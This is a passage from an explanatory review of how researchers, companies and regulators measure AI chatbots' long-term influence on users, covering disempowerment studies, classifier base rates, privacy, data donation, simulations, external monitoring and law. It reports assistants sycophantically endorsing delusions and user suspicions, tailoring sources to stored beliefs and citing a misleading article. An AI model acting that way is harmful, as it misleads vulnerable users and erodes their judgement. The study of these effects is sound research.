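The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two rates to 560,000 and 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users. The categories overlap, so adding the figures would count some people twice. OpenAI described its rates as initial estimates that might change materially, and warned that later measurements might not be comparable.

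The company reported at the same time that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable replies in such conversations by 65% to 80%. This figure measures changes in ChatGPT's replies and does not show whether users fared any better. It also depends on what counts as undesirable, and clinicians who judged sample replies agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

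Sharma and colleagues tried to measure disempowerment, which is harder to define than distress. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the forest is scrubland, press them into ranking jobs above wildlife when they care more about wildlife, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

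Researchers can rarely tell a person's values from a transcript, so the study mostly measures the *potential* for disempowerment. It compares this potential to that of a doctor, who has great power to mislead a patient but usually doesn't. The potential for reality distortion is high when, for example, the assistant confirms a delusion. For the other two kinds of disempowerment, the potential depends on how far users hand over their moral judgements or personal decisions. The study counts disempowerment as *actualised* only if the conversation contains a sign of it, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant wrote.

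They applied these definitions to 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, rating each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. Reality distortion potential was the kind most often rated severe, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Actualised reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations and actualised action distortion in 0.018%. They found no actualised distortion of value judgements.

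The rate varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5% on health and wellness, about 5% on society and culture, and less than 1% on software development. Software made up roughly 40% of all conversations, which lowered the overall rate.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for four "amplifying factors": treating the AI as an authority, being attached to it, relying on it, and being vulnerable, such as during a crisis. They do not count these as disempowerment in themselves. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one conversation in 300. Disempowerment potential and signs that it had been realised were generally more common the more severe each factor was. Those signs were most strongly linked to treating the AI as an authority and being attached to it.

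The descriptions of conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential resemble the loops in the delusion studies. Users brought a suspicion, Claude endorsed it, and the users built on the endorsement, so most of these conversations escalated. Invented facts were much rarer than excessive agreement. Conversations in which people handed over moral judgements or decisions to Claude mostly stayed at the same level.

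The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Signs of actualised disempowerment rose that summer and then fell. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it unfolded over several months. It also occurred within high-risk subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it. The people who give ratings may have changed, though. If better models made fewer ordinary mistakes for users to complain about, troubled conversations would make up a larger share of the ratings even if they hadn't become more common.

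Users in the study gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to the average conversation. They also rated conversations highly when they had apparently adopted a false belief, though not when they regretted an action. A company that trained directly on these ratings could therefore have the same problem OpenAI had with its sycophantic update. A separate test used 360 artificial prompts and chose answers with one of Anthropic's standard preference models, which predict what people will prefer. This did not change the rate of disempowering replies much.

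### What the totals leave out

Most of these figures count conversations, and the share of conversations about a subject can differ greatly from the share of people who discuss it. If 30% of users discuss their mental health in one of every 20 conversations, and everyone has the same number of conversations, the subject comes up in only 1.5% of them. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought mental health support from it, including almost half of those with severe psychological distress.

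OpenAI's weekly rates count people, but they don't show whether the same people are counted each week. If 0.15% of users show strong attachment in any given week, the share over a year could be 0.15%, if they are always the same people, which would suggest a small group with a lasting problem. It could also be as high as 7.8%, if they are different people every week, which would suggest a much larger group who each showed strong attachment for one week.

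Companies also can't see what happens outside the chat. Someone who sends a message that Claude wrote and loses a friend over it may never tell Claude. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues think their rates of actualised disempowerment are probably too low. Classifier errors could instead make the rates too high. The classifier's rating was within one severity level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but this counts a "moderate" rating as a match even when a person would call the conversation mild.

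The totals also lack a comparison group. Some of the 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania would have had them without ChatGPT, and nobody knows how many. Even with a comparison group, a simple comparison can mislead. In a preliminary set of 398,707 conversations, OpenAI found that most emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. But when OpenAI and MIT randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice conversations were more emotional. People who wanted an emotional conversation had probably been choosing voice.

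### Eleven false alarms for every real one

Rare problems are also difficult to count. Imagine that an assistant has harmed one user in 1,000, and that a classifier catches 90% of the people affected while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not affected | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
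| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, about one in twelve, are correct. The classifier performs well on each group, but the unaffected group is so large that the 1% wrongly flagged outnumber everyone who has been harmed. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote to its rates, comparing it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

A company that knows its classifier's error rates can correct the total. It subtracts the false-flag rate from the share of users flagged, then divides by the difference between the flagging rates for affected and unaffected users. Here, (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, the true figure. But a small error in the assumed rates can make the result badly wrong. If the company assumed a false-flag rate of 1% when it was really 0.9%, the formula would give a rate slightly below zero.

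Trends are just as easy to misread. If the number of people harmed doubled, flags would rise from 1,089 to 1,178. If nobody else were harmed but the false-flag rate rose from 1% to 1.1%, perhaps because users had started writing more fiction about delusions, flags would rise to 1,189, which is nearly the same increase. A published trend therefore means little unless the company regularly has people check a sample of conversations, including some that the classifier did not flag.

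### The case for following individuals

Sharma and colleagues want future studies to analyse many conversations by the same person, because the effects they describe may compound. Mitchell and colleagues would also use such records to intervene. They suggest measuring the signs in someone's chats over time and looking for the point at which change speeds up, so that the system could become more cautious before the person came to harm. They do not test this proposal.

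Repeated measurement could also reduce false alarms. If the classifier in the example checked each flagged person again, and its errors on the two checks were independent, it would flag 81 affected people and about 10 others twice, so nearly nine in ten of those flags would be correct. But real errors tend to repeat, as when a novelist writing about a paranoid character triggers the classifier every week.

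OpenAI already carries some information about risk from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A request that looks harmless alone may look different if the user discussed suicide the day before. In the company's tests of risk spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. When reviewed, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes.

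These summaries cover self-harm and violence, but not a user's slow loss of friends or of confidence in their own judgement, which would be much harder to detect. Clinicians know many of the warning signs of suicide, but researchers have not yet established which pattern of chats comes before a harmful dependence on AI.

### Objections to a longer watch

A record of how someone changes reveals more than any single chat it is based on. Salha-Galvan and Xu explain in *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) that harmless details can become sensitive when combined. A calendar entry, an old conversation and a few recommendations might together reveal that a person is having medical treatment. Phang and colleagues protected users by storing only labels, but a dated series of loneliness and dependence labels linked to an account is still an intimate profile.

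Such a profile would also lack the protection that a therapist's notes have. Chats with an AI feel private, but Christakis (2026) points out in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that nothing like professional secrecy governs them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants companies to require a warrant before giving chat logs to the police, resist unlawful bulk requests and publish the number of demands they receive.

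Companies are under growing pressure to share more. According to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026), OpenAI knew about a British Columbia woman's conversations with ChatGPT, and considered reporting her to the authorities, months before she carried out a mass shooting. A company that reports users whenever it is worried will mostly report people who were never going to hurt anyone, for the reason explained in the worked example, though many people will feel that OpenAI should have acted in this case.

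Monitoring could also make users more guarded, just as taking part in a study can. In a passage in Briefly's *AI Chatbot Companies Should Protect Your Conversations From Bulk Surveillance*, EFF warns that without privacy protections "users would be chilled in their use of AI systems". That would make the monitoring less reliable, because some of the people in most trouble might hide it or move to another service. The company's figures would then improve without anyone being better off.

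OpenAI also defines the behaviour it wants, trains its models towards that definition and reports how often they meet it, although clinicians advise it and score some of the replies. This gives it an interest in mild definitions and good results. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over its plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, does not trust it to keep its promises, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*. She fears that advertising could turn the medical worries and relationship problems people have confided into a tool for manipulating them. A file on when each user is most vulnerable would be even more valuable to an advertiser.

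A company's study of its own records can be useful. The Anthropic paper, for example, reports an apparent rise in harmful patterns and users' approval of them. But Anthropic could have chosen not to publish these findings, just as OpenAI did not publish its figures on life advice.

### Limits that might make tracking acceptable

One approach is to restrict what the records are used for. OpenAI says that it keeps safety summaries for a limited time, uses them only for serious safety concerns and does not treat them as general memory. The announcement doesn't specify how long, so users have to take the time limit on trust.

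Another option is to ask for users' consent first. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adult users name a person the company may alert if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. The contact must accept the role. When the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and encourages the user to get in touch first. Trained staff then review the case, which removes many of the false alarms a classifier alone would produce. If they share the concern, the contact receives a brief notice with no transcript. Asking for consent addresses much of the privacy objection, but the feature doesn't cover people who never sign up. Someone who is coming to believe that only a chatbot understands them may be especially unlikely to sign up.

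Technical safeguards can prevent the company itself from reading the conversations. CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* describes a system being tested with some business customers. It looks for risks across several interactions and sends OpenAI only a signal of the type of activity involved. Mitchell and colleagues suggest federated logging, which can keep raw records on users' devices, and local differential privacy, which adds random noise to each person's data before the company receives it.

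Noise of this kind protects people's privacy well, but it prevents early warning about individuals. Suppose each user's device reports truthfully whether the user shows signs of dependence three-quarters of the time, and gives the opposite answer otherwise. If one user in 1,000 is affected, a company with reports from 100 million people could estimate the rate as 0.1%, give or take about 0.02 percentage points. Yet a person whose device reported "yes" would have only about a 0.3% chance of being affected, so the company could not tell whom to help.

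The choice of limits depends on what the tracking is for. Noisy or anonymous totals are enough to show that a new model has made dependence more common, and the company can then change the model for everyone. To warn a particular person, the company needs identifiable records. Using them seems justified for an immediate danger to life, especially with the person's consent. The case is much weaker for gradual influence, because no one has a tested warning sign and most alerts would be wrong. Sharma and colleagues suggest studying a gentler option, in which the assistant occasionally asks the user how the relationship is going. They also suggest that a model that remembers a user's values might distort those values less, though it would have to store very personal information.

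These limits would be more credible if outsiders could test them. Salha-Galvan and Xu want privacy audits to examine what a system retrieves, infers and retains over a long series of interactions, and whether it needs that information for the task. Such an audit could confirm that a company deletes its notes about a person's worst week when it says it does. To find out whether the notes had helped anyone, researchers would still have to compare users the company had tracked with similar people it had not.

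## Tracking influence from outside the company

Researchers outside the companies can study AI products without a company's permission. They can ask people to share their chats, use software to simulate users, ask an assistant the same questions every week, or collect users' reports of harm. These methods don't rely on a company to publish bad news about itself, but they provide much less data than the millions of accounts a company can search.

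### Chats that users hand over

In data donation, users give researchers their own conversation records. Most of the conversations took place before the user had heard of the study, so the study can't have changed what they wrote in them. Donated records can also cover products from several companies, which no company's own records do.

Fang, Karny and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Wrapped*, describe a way to do this without researchers reading the chats. From December 2025 to February 2026, they recruited American adults through social media and offered each a playful report on their year with AI, modelled on Spotify's annual summaries for its listeners. The process works as follows:

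1. The participant exports their history from ChatGPT, Claude or both, uploads it and deletes anything they want to keep private.
2. Software replaces names, places, organisations, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders.
3. The software keeps only messages the participant wrote in 2025. It removes code and very short messages, and cuts long ones off after 400 characters.
4. A version of GPT-5 reads the remaining text and writes a profile. This includes five frequent topics, three "red flags" (uses of AI that might cause trouble later), three "green flags" (healthy uses) and a description of how the person treats the AI. OpenAI has agreed not to retain the data.
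5. The participant receives the report, and the researchers keep only the results of the analysis.
6. Other models help sort the items from all the profiles into themes.

The study covered 48,495 conversations from 82 participants. Of these participants, 75.6% frequently discussed existential or emotional themes, and 73.2% received a red flag for relying too much on AI to manage their emotions or working life.

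The second figure does not measure how common over-reliance is. The prompt required three red flags for every participant, so even someone with entirely healthy habits would have received three. It also specified the tone of a comedian's roast and included an instruction to avoid "very shameful experiences", which may have hidden the most serious cases. The over-reliance flag did not become more common with use, going to 8 of the 11 people who had fewer than 100 conversations in the year and 10 of the 16 who had more than 1,000.

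Heavy users were more likely to discuss existential themes (15 of 16, compared with 5 of 11 light users). Fang and colleagues suggest that sustained use may turn an AI from a tool into something closer to a thinking partner. But people who enjoy talking about the meaning of life may have more reason to keep chatting. Each profile summarises a whole year, so it can't show whether the heavy use or the interest in these themes came first. The analysis also leaves out the chatbot's replies, so it can't detect the chatbot's side of a feedback loop. Researchers could learn more from the same exports by following the messages in order, as Cheng and colleagues did with their 52 donors.

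The hardest problem to fix is that donors choose to take part. In this sample, 61% were men, 72% were under 35 and two-thirds had a degree. Some participants worried that the researchers would judge them, despite the privacy protections. Exporting a chat history also ranges from "cumbersome to impossible" depending on the provider. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users depend on it heavily but are half as likely as other users to donate their chats. Only about 5% of donors would then be heavily dependent. Recruiting more donors in the same way would reduce the margin of error without correcting this underestimate.

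### A month with a simulated child

Researchers can't ethically give a vulnerable six-year-old an untested AI companion for a month to see what goes wrong. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play the users instead. Their system, Theater-Stage-Judge (TSJ), simulates people aged 3 to 29 who talk to a companion every day for 30 days.

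On each simulated day, one model writes three possible scenes, and a partly random process picks one. Another model plays the user, working from an inner monologue based on scores from 0 to 1 for traits such as separation anxiety and craving for attachment. The simulated user and the companion talk for up to seven turns. A "director" model then reads the conversation and adjusts each score by no more than 0.2. Before the next conversation, a memory system gives both sides the most relevant notes from earlier days. Finally, GPT-4.1 rates the companion's behaviour from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent).

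Shen and colleagues tested six models as companions on 24 kinds of risk, with users at three levels of psychological vulnerability, for a total of 432 simulated relationships and 12,960 simulated days. The companions handled explicit dangers fairly well. They did worst at encouraging young adults to make their own decisions (average score 1.92) and to keep up their relationships with other people (2.06). GPT-4o and one other model scored lower with moderately vulnerable users than with highly vulnerable ones. The researchers suggest that open distress triggers safeguards that subtler signs do not.

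Their main claim is that short tests overestimate safety. For each relationship, they checked whether the companion's average score so far was at least as high as its score on the first day. The share of relationships that met this standard fell during the month, ending between 37.5% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 55.6% for GPT-4o. After day 20, or 140 turns, the share fell by only another 1.39 percentage points on average. The researchers conclude that a test needs about 140 turns to give a stable estimate of risk.

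However, this measure would fall even if the companions' behaviour never got worse. Suppose a companion scores 4 on a random half of days and 2 on the rest, throughout the month. If it scores 2 on the first day, its average can never fall below 2. If it scores 4 on the first day, its average falls below 4 the first time it scores 2. The share of relationships that meet the standard would drop to 75% on day 2 and 56% on day 4, then level off at about 50%.

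A companion that usually scores well would do especially badly on this measure, because its first score would usually be high. This may be why Shen and colleagues found that GPT-5 had the best average safety score but the second-lowest share, at 43.1%. We therefore can't tell from the curves whether a companion deteriorated or just happened to start with a good day. The figure of 140 turns may partly reflect how long a running average takes to settle. Comparing average scores at the start and end of the month would be a better test of whether long relationships make companions less safe.

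The simulation provides even less evidence about changes in users. Three experts rescored 100 of the conversations, and their consensus agreed well with the judge (a weighted kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). But they checked only the judge's scores for the companion's behaviour. A language model set how much each simulated child's separation anxiety rose or fell, and a real child might have reacted differently or lost interest. Shen and colleagues present TSJ as a way to probe companions for risks, not as representative of their users.

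### Forecasting where a system is heading

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a broader set of simulations for systems that adapt to their users. Testers would run many copies of a system through long series of sessions in test environments, which the paper calls sandboxes. The inputs could come from a script, from simulated users who react to the system, or from the system's own choices about what to do next. At regular intervals, the testers would pause the system's learning and measure its abilities and tendencies.

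Pacchiardi and colleagues would then use the results to train a forecasting monitor. Each run would supply examples of a system's state, the inputs that followed and how the system behaved afterwards. From these, the monitor would learn to predict how an account in real use was likely to change. It would also estimate its own uncertainty and warn when the account's behaviour was becoming hard to predict. If it worked, a company could intervene before an assistant became markedly more sycophantic towards a particular user. The paper cites one early example, in which a statistical model predicted how a language model's behaviour would change as evidence built up in its context window, but forecasting the effects of months of stored memory is much more ambitious.

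It may be impossible if tiny differences between accounts grow exponentially. Suppose a difference of size *d*₀ grows at a rate of λ per session. It reaches size *D* after

*T* = (1/λ) ln(*D*/*d*₀)

sessions. If the difference doubles every session, one that starts at a thousandth of the size that matters will matter after about ten sessions, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten more sessions. Randomness in the model's answers would not necessarily remove this sensitivity.

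How quickly differences grow in real products is an open question. Chen found no such growth, though only in single conversations. Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest designing systems to be easier to forecast. Developers could use update rules that make small differences shrink, limit how much experience a system accumulates, or add circuit-breakers that pause or reverse its learning when forecasts become unreliable. Such update rules might make the system less personalised, since the effects of differences in what two users said long ago would tend to fade.

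An independent laboratory could build a sandbox for any system it can run. Using a monitor on real accounts would be harder, because the monitor needs the account's full state, which normally only the company has. The monitor would also forecast only the system's behaviour, so researchers would still have to find out how that behaviour affected the person.

### The same questions every week

Outsiders can also test the products directly. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) calls for researchers to put the same questions to the main models every day or week and keep a permanent record of the answers. Companies may change a model or its standing instructions without announcing it, and nobody can put new questions to the earlier version afterwards.

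Metaxa and Engler's system, AI Watchman, queries language models about hundreds of topics every week. It found that GPT-4.1 may have refused to discuss topics related to Israel more often in August 2025. A month later, while Texas legislators were debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion, but its refusal rate returned to normal within a week. Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that such observations can't establish why an answer changed.

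This kind of monitoring works well for behaviour that a model shows to all users. For example, a daily test for flattery might have quickly detected the short-lived sycophantic update to GPT-4o, while a weekly test could have missed it.

Testing models from outside the company is expensive because their answers are partly random. Metaxa and Engler find that researchers need to repeat each prompt 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. Even then, if a model refuses a prompt 20% of the time, the margin of error from 20 repeats is about 18 percentage points. Researchers can detect smaller changes by combining many prompts on the same subject. They may also face legal threats, since some social media companies have used legal action to discourage research. Metaxa and Engler want legislators to protect those who test AI systems in the public interest.

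Personalisation multiplies the number of answers researchers have to collect. Suppose they test 300 prompts on ten models every week, with 20 repeats of each. They would collect 3.12 million answers a year. To see how the answers varied across 50 user histories, they would need 156 million.

Outside researchers would also have to choose the histories. A clean test account has the starting state *z*₀, which contains no real user's history. Researchers can change its *z* by filling the account with invented chats, but 20 yes-or-no facts about a user allow more than a million combinations. Invented chats also lack the feedback loop of real use, in which someone takes the assistant's advice and later returns to discuss what happened. If the account's memory is on, it may also store the test questions, so the twentieth repeat may go to a slightly different system from the first.

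### One sentence of memory

Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, avoids some of these problems by testing models outside the commercial products. Hagar's framework, TRACE, runs a model inside open-source software that connects it to tools such as web search. The researcher writes the memory, controls what the tools return and records everything the model receives. Each run starts fresh, so one test can't affect the next.

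Hagar used TRACE to ask six recent models five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, every model got the same ten search results. Nine came from a balanced mix of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and the tenth contained a false claim or conspiracy theory. For a given model and question, only the memory varied. It was either empty or held a note of one or two sentences about the user. Hagar ran each combination ten times, for 3,000 trials in total. The table gives the average effect of the main notes compared with an empty memory. Political balance runs from −1 (the first three sources all lean left) to +1 (they all lean right).

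| Note about the user | Effect on the sources cited |
|---|---|
| Likes a named left-leaning publisher | Publisher among the first three sources in 33 more answers per 100 |
| Likes a named centrist publisher | Same effect, in 33 more answers per 100 |
| Likes a named right-leaning publisher | Same effect, in 39 more answers per 100 |
| Is a Republican | Balance shifts right by 0.125 |
| Is a Democrat | No significant shift |
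| Distrusts mainstream media and has a theory about the integrity of the election | Balance shifts right by 0.123, and the misleading article appears in 6.3 more answers per 100 |
| Keeps a houseplant on their desk | No detectable effect |

The shift for a Republican user is equivalent to swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about one answer in five. Notes about the user's occupation had no significant effect, even though Hagar chose two jobs strongly associated with one party or the other.

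These results from current models add to the evidence that what a system stores about a person changes its answers. When the memory of GPT-6 Luna, which people on ChatGPT's free plan use, named a right-leaning publisher, that publisher's share of appearances among the first three sources rose from 8% to 58%. Many users would welcome more articles from a newspaper they like, so the effect of distrust is more worrying. Claude Opus 5.5 cited the misleading article in 24% of its answers with no memory and in 54% when the note described a user who distrusted the media. The three OpenAI models never cited it. Hagar notes that citing an article does not mean endorsing it, but a citation can still lead people to it.

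The effects may differ in commercial products. TRACE placed the note immediately before every question, whereas ChatGPT and Gemini don't use stored information in every reply. Memories in real products also contain many more details, some of which may conflict. The experiment shows how a particular note affects a model's choice of sources, but it involved no readers, so it can't show whether those sources would change anyone's mind.

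### Harm that users can report

Users can judge what an answer means to them in a way that an outside tester can't. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that auditors usually assume that they can define harm before anyone uses a system, that harm is the same for everyone in a demographic group, and that it doesn't change over time. Cha thinks personalisation undermines all three. For example, one user may enjoy food recommendations based on their cultural background, while another with the same background finds them stereotyped. A year later, the first user may find them stereotyped too.

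Cha wants products to let people mark a reply as harmful during the conversation and, if they wish, explain why. They could change their minds later, and could read other users' descriptions of harm and adopt, edit or reject them. The marks would directly affect how the system treated the person who made them. Most audits instead produce a report for the developer, who decides whether to act on it.

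But reporting harm takes work, and Cha warns that the work would fall most heavily on people whose lives and values differ from those the model treats as normal. They would see more bad answers and have to correct them more often, with no guarantee that the corrections would help. They might also have to reveal more about themselves. For instance, a user who wanted an assistant to stop making wrong assumptions about their family might have to explain their religion or immigration history. Shared descriptions would save people from explaining every harm themselves, and Cha insists that nobody's safety should depend on doing this work.

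Cha deliberately limits the argument to harms that users can identify and feel bad about, which excludes some of the most serious forms of long-term influence. While Allan Brooks believed that ChatGPT was helping him make a historic discovery, he had little reason to report its encouragement as harmful. The same is true of the users in Sharma and colleagues' study who approved of conversations that had apparently misled them.

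Gradual dependence is hard to report for a different reason. There may be no particular reply to mark. Someone might enjoy every evening with a companion and notice only after two years that they have stopped seeing their friends. If the companion has also changed what they want from other people, as Kirk and colleagues fear, they may not see this as a loss.

Cha's proposal to let users revise their reports would help with some of these cases. A person who recovers from a delusion could mark the replies that strengthened it, and researchers could learn from the pattern. But the reports would come too late to protect that person, and people who never recovered would not file them. Relatives might notice the problem sooner, but acting on their reports would create new risks to the user's privacy.

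These cases are also a reason not to rely on users alone to define harm. Cha accepts that some outputs, such as slurs, are widely agreed to be harmful, and there is a good case for treating endorsements of delusions the same way. Testers can look for such endorsements in advance, whether or not the user would object. Cha's approach is more useful for answers whose harm depends on what they mean to a particular person.

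### What the law can compel

Without legal powers, outsiders depend on what users volunteer and what they can observe directly. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT joined this group as a search engine on 31 August 2026. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's systemic risks, including those to minors and to users' mental well-being. This duty covers risks across the service and does not require OpenAI to establish what happened to any particular user.

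It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the duty covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not settled the question.

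The DSA gives researchers two routes to data, described in *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) by Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator. Under Article 40(12), researchers can apply to a company for publicly accessible data, such as public posts. This route does not cover private conversations with a chatbot. Verfassungsblog (2025), a website on constitutional law, gives private Facebook messages as an example of excluded data.

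Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a national regulator can request non-public data. Their project must help people understand systemic risks in the EU or assess what a company is doing about them, and the European Commission (2025) says they must publish the results free of charge. A study of emotional dependence on ChatGPT could plausibly qualify, since mental well-being is one of the risks OpenAI has to assess. Researchers might therefore get access to conversation records, but this is far from certain. They would have to show that they could protect users' privacy, and OpenAI might argue that ordinary chats fall outside the designation. Nobody can test this until OpenAI's duties begin. Even a successful request would provide only the company's records, not data on how ChatGPT affects users' lives.

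Access has been slow for other services. The process opened in October 2025, and by 20 May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests but obtained no data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). By September, Vermeulen and Lemoine cited one project under way, in which AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, was using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI-written summaries draw readers away from news sites. These rules don't cover AI companions with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU, however intensely people use them.

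US state laws on companion chatbots mainly aim to prevent suicide. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The reports cannot include personal information about users, so they will not contain conversation records or show what happened to anyone after a referral. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in crisis, that the service had grown or that its software had become more sensitive to signs of crisis.

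New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. As passed, it requires no regular reports and gives researchers no access to data.

California's law also lets people sue if a violation injures them. A court could then examine the injured person's conversations alongside what happened to them, but only after the harm had occurred.
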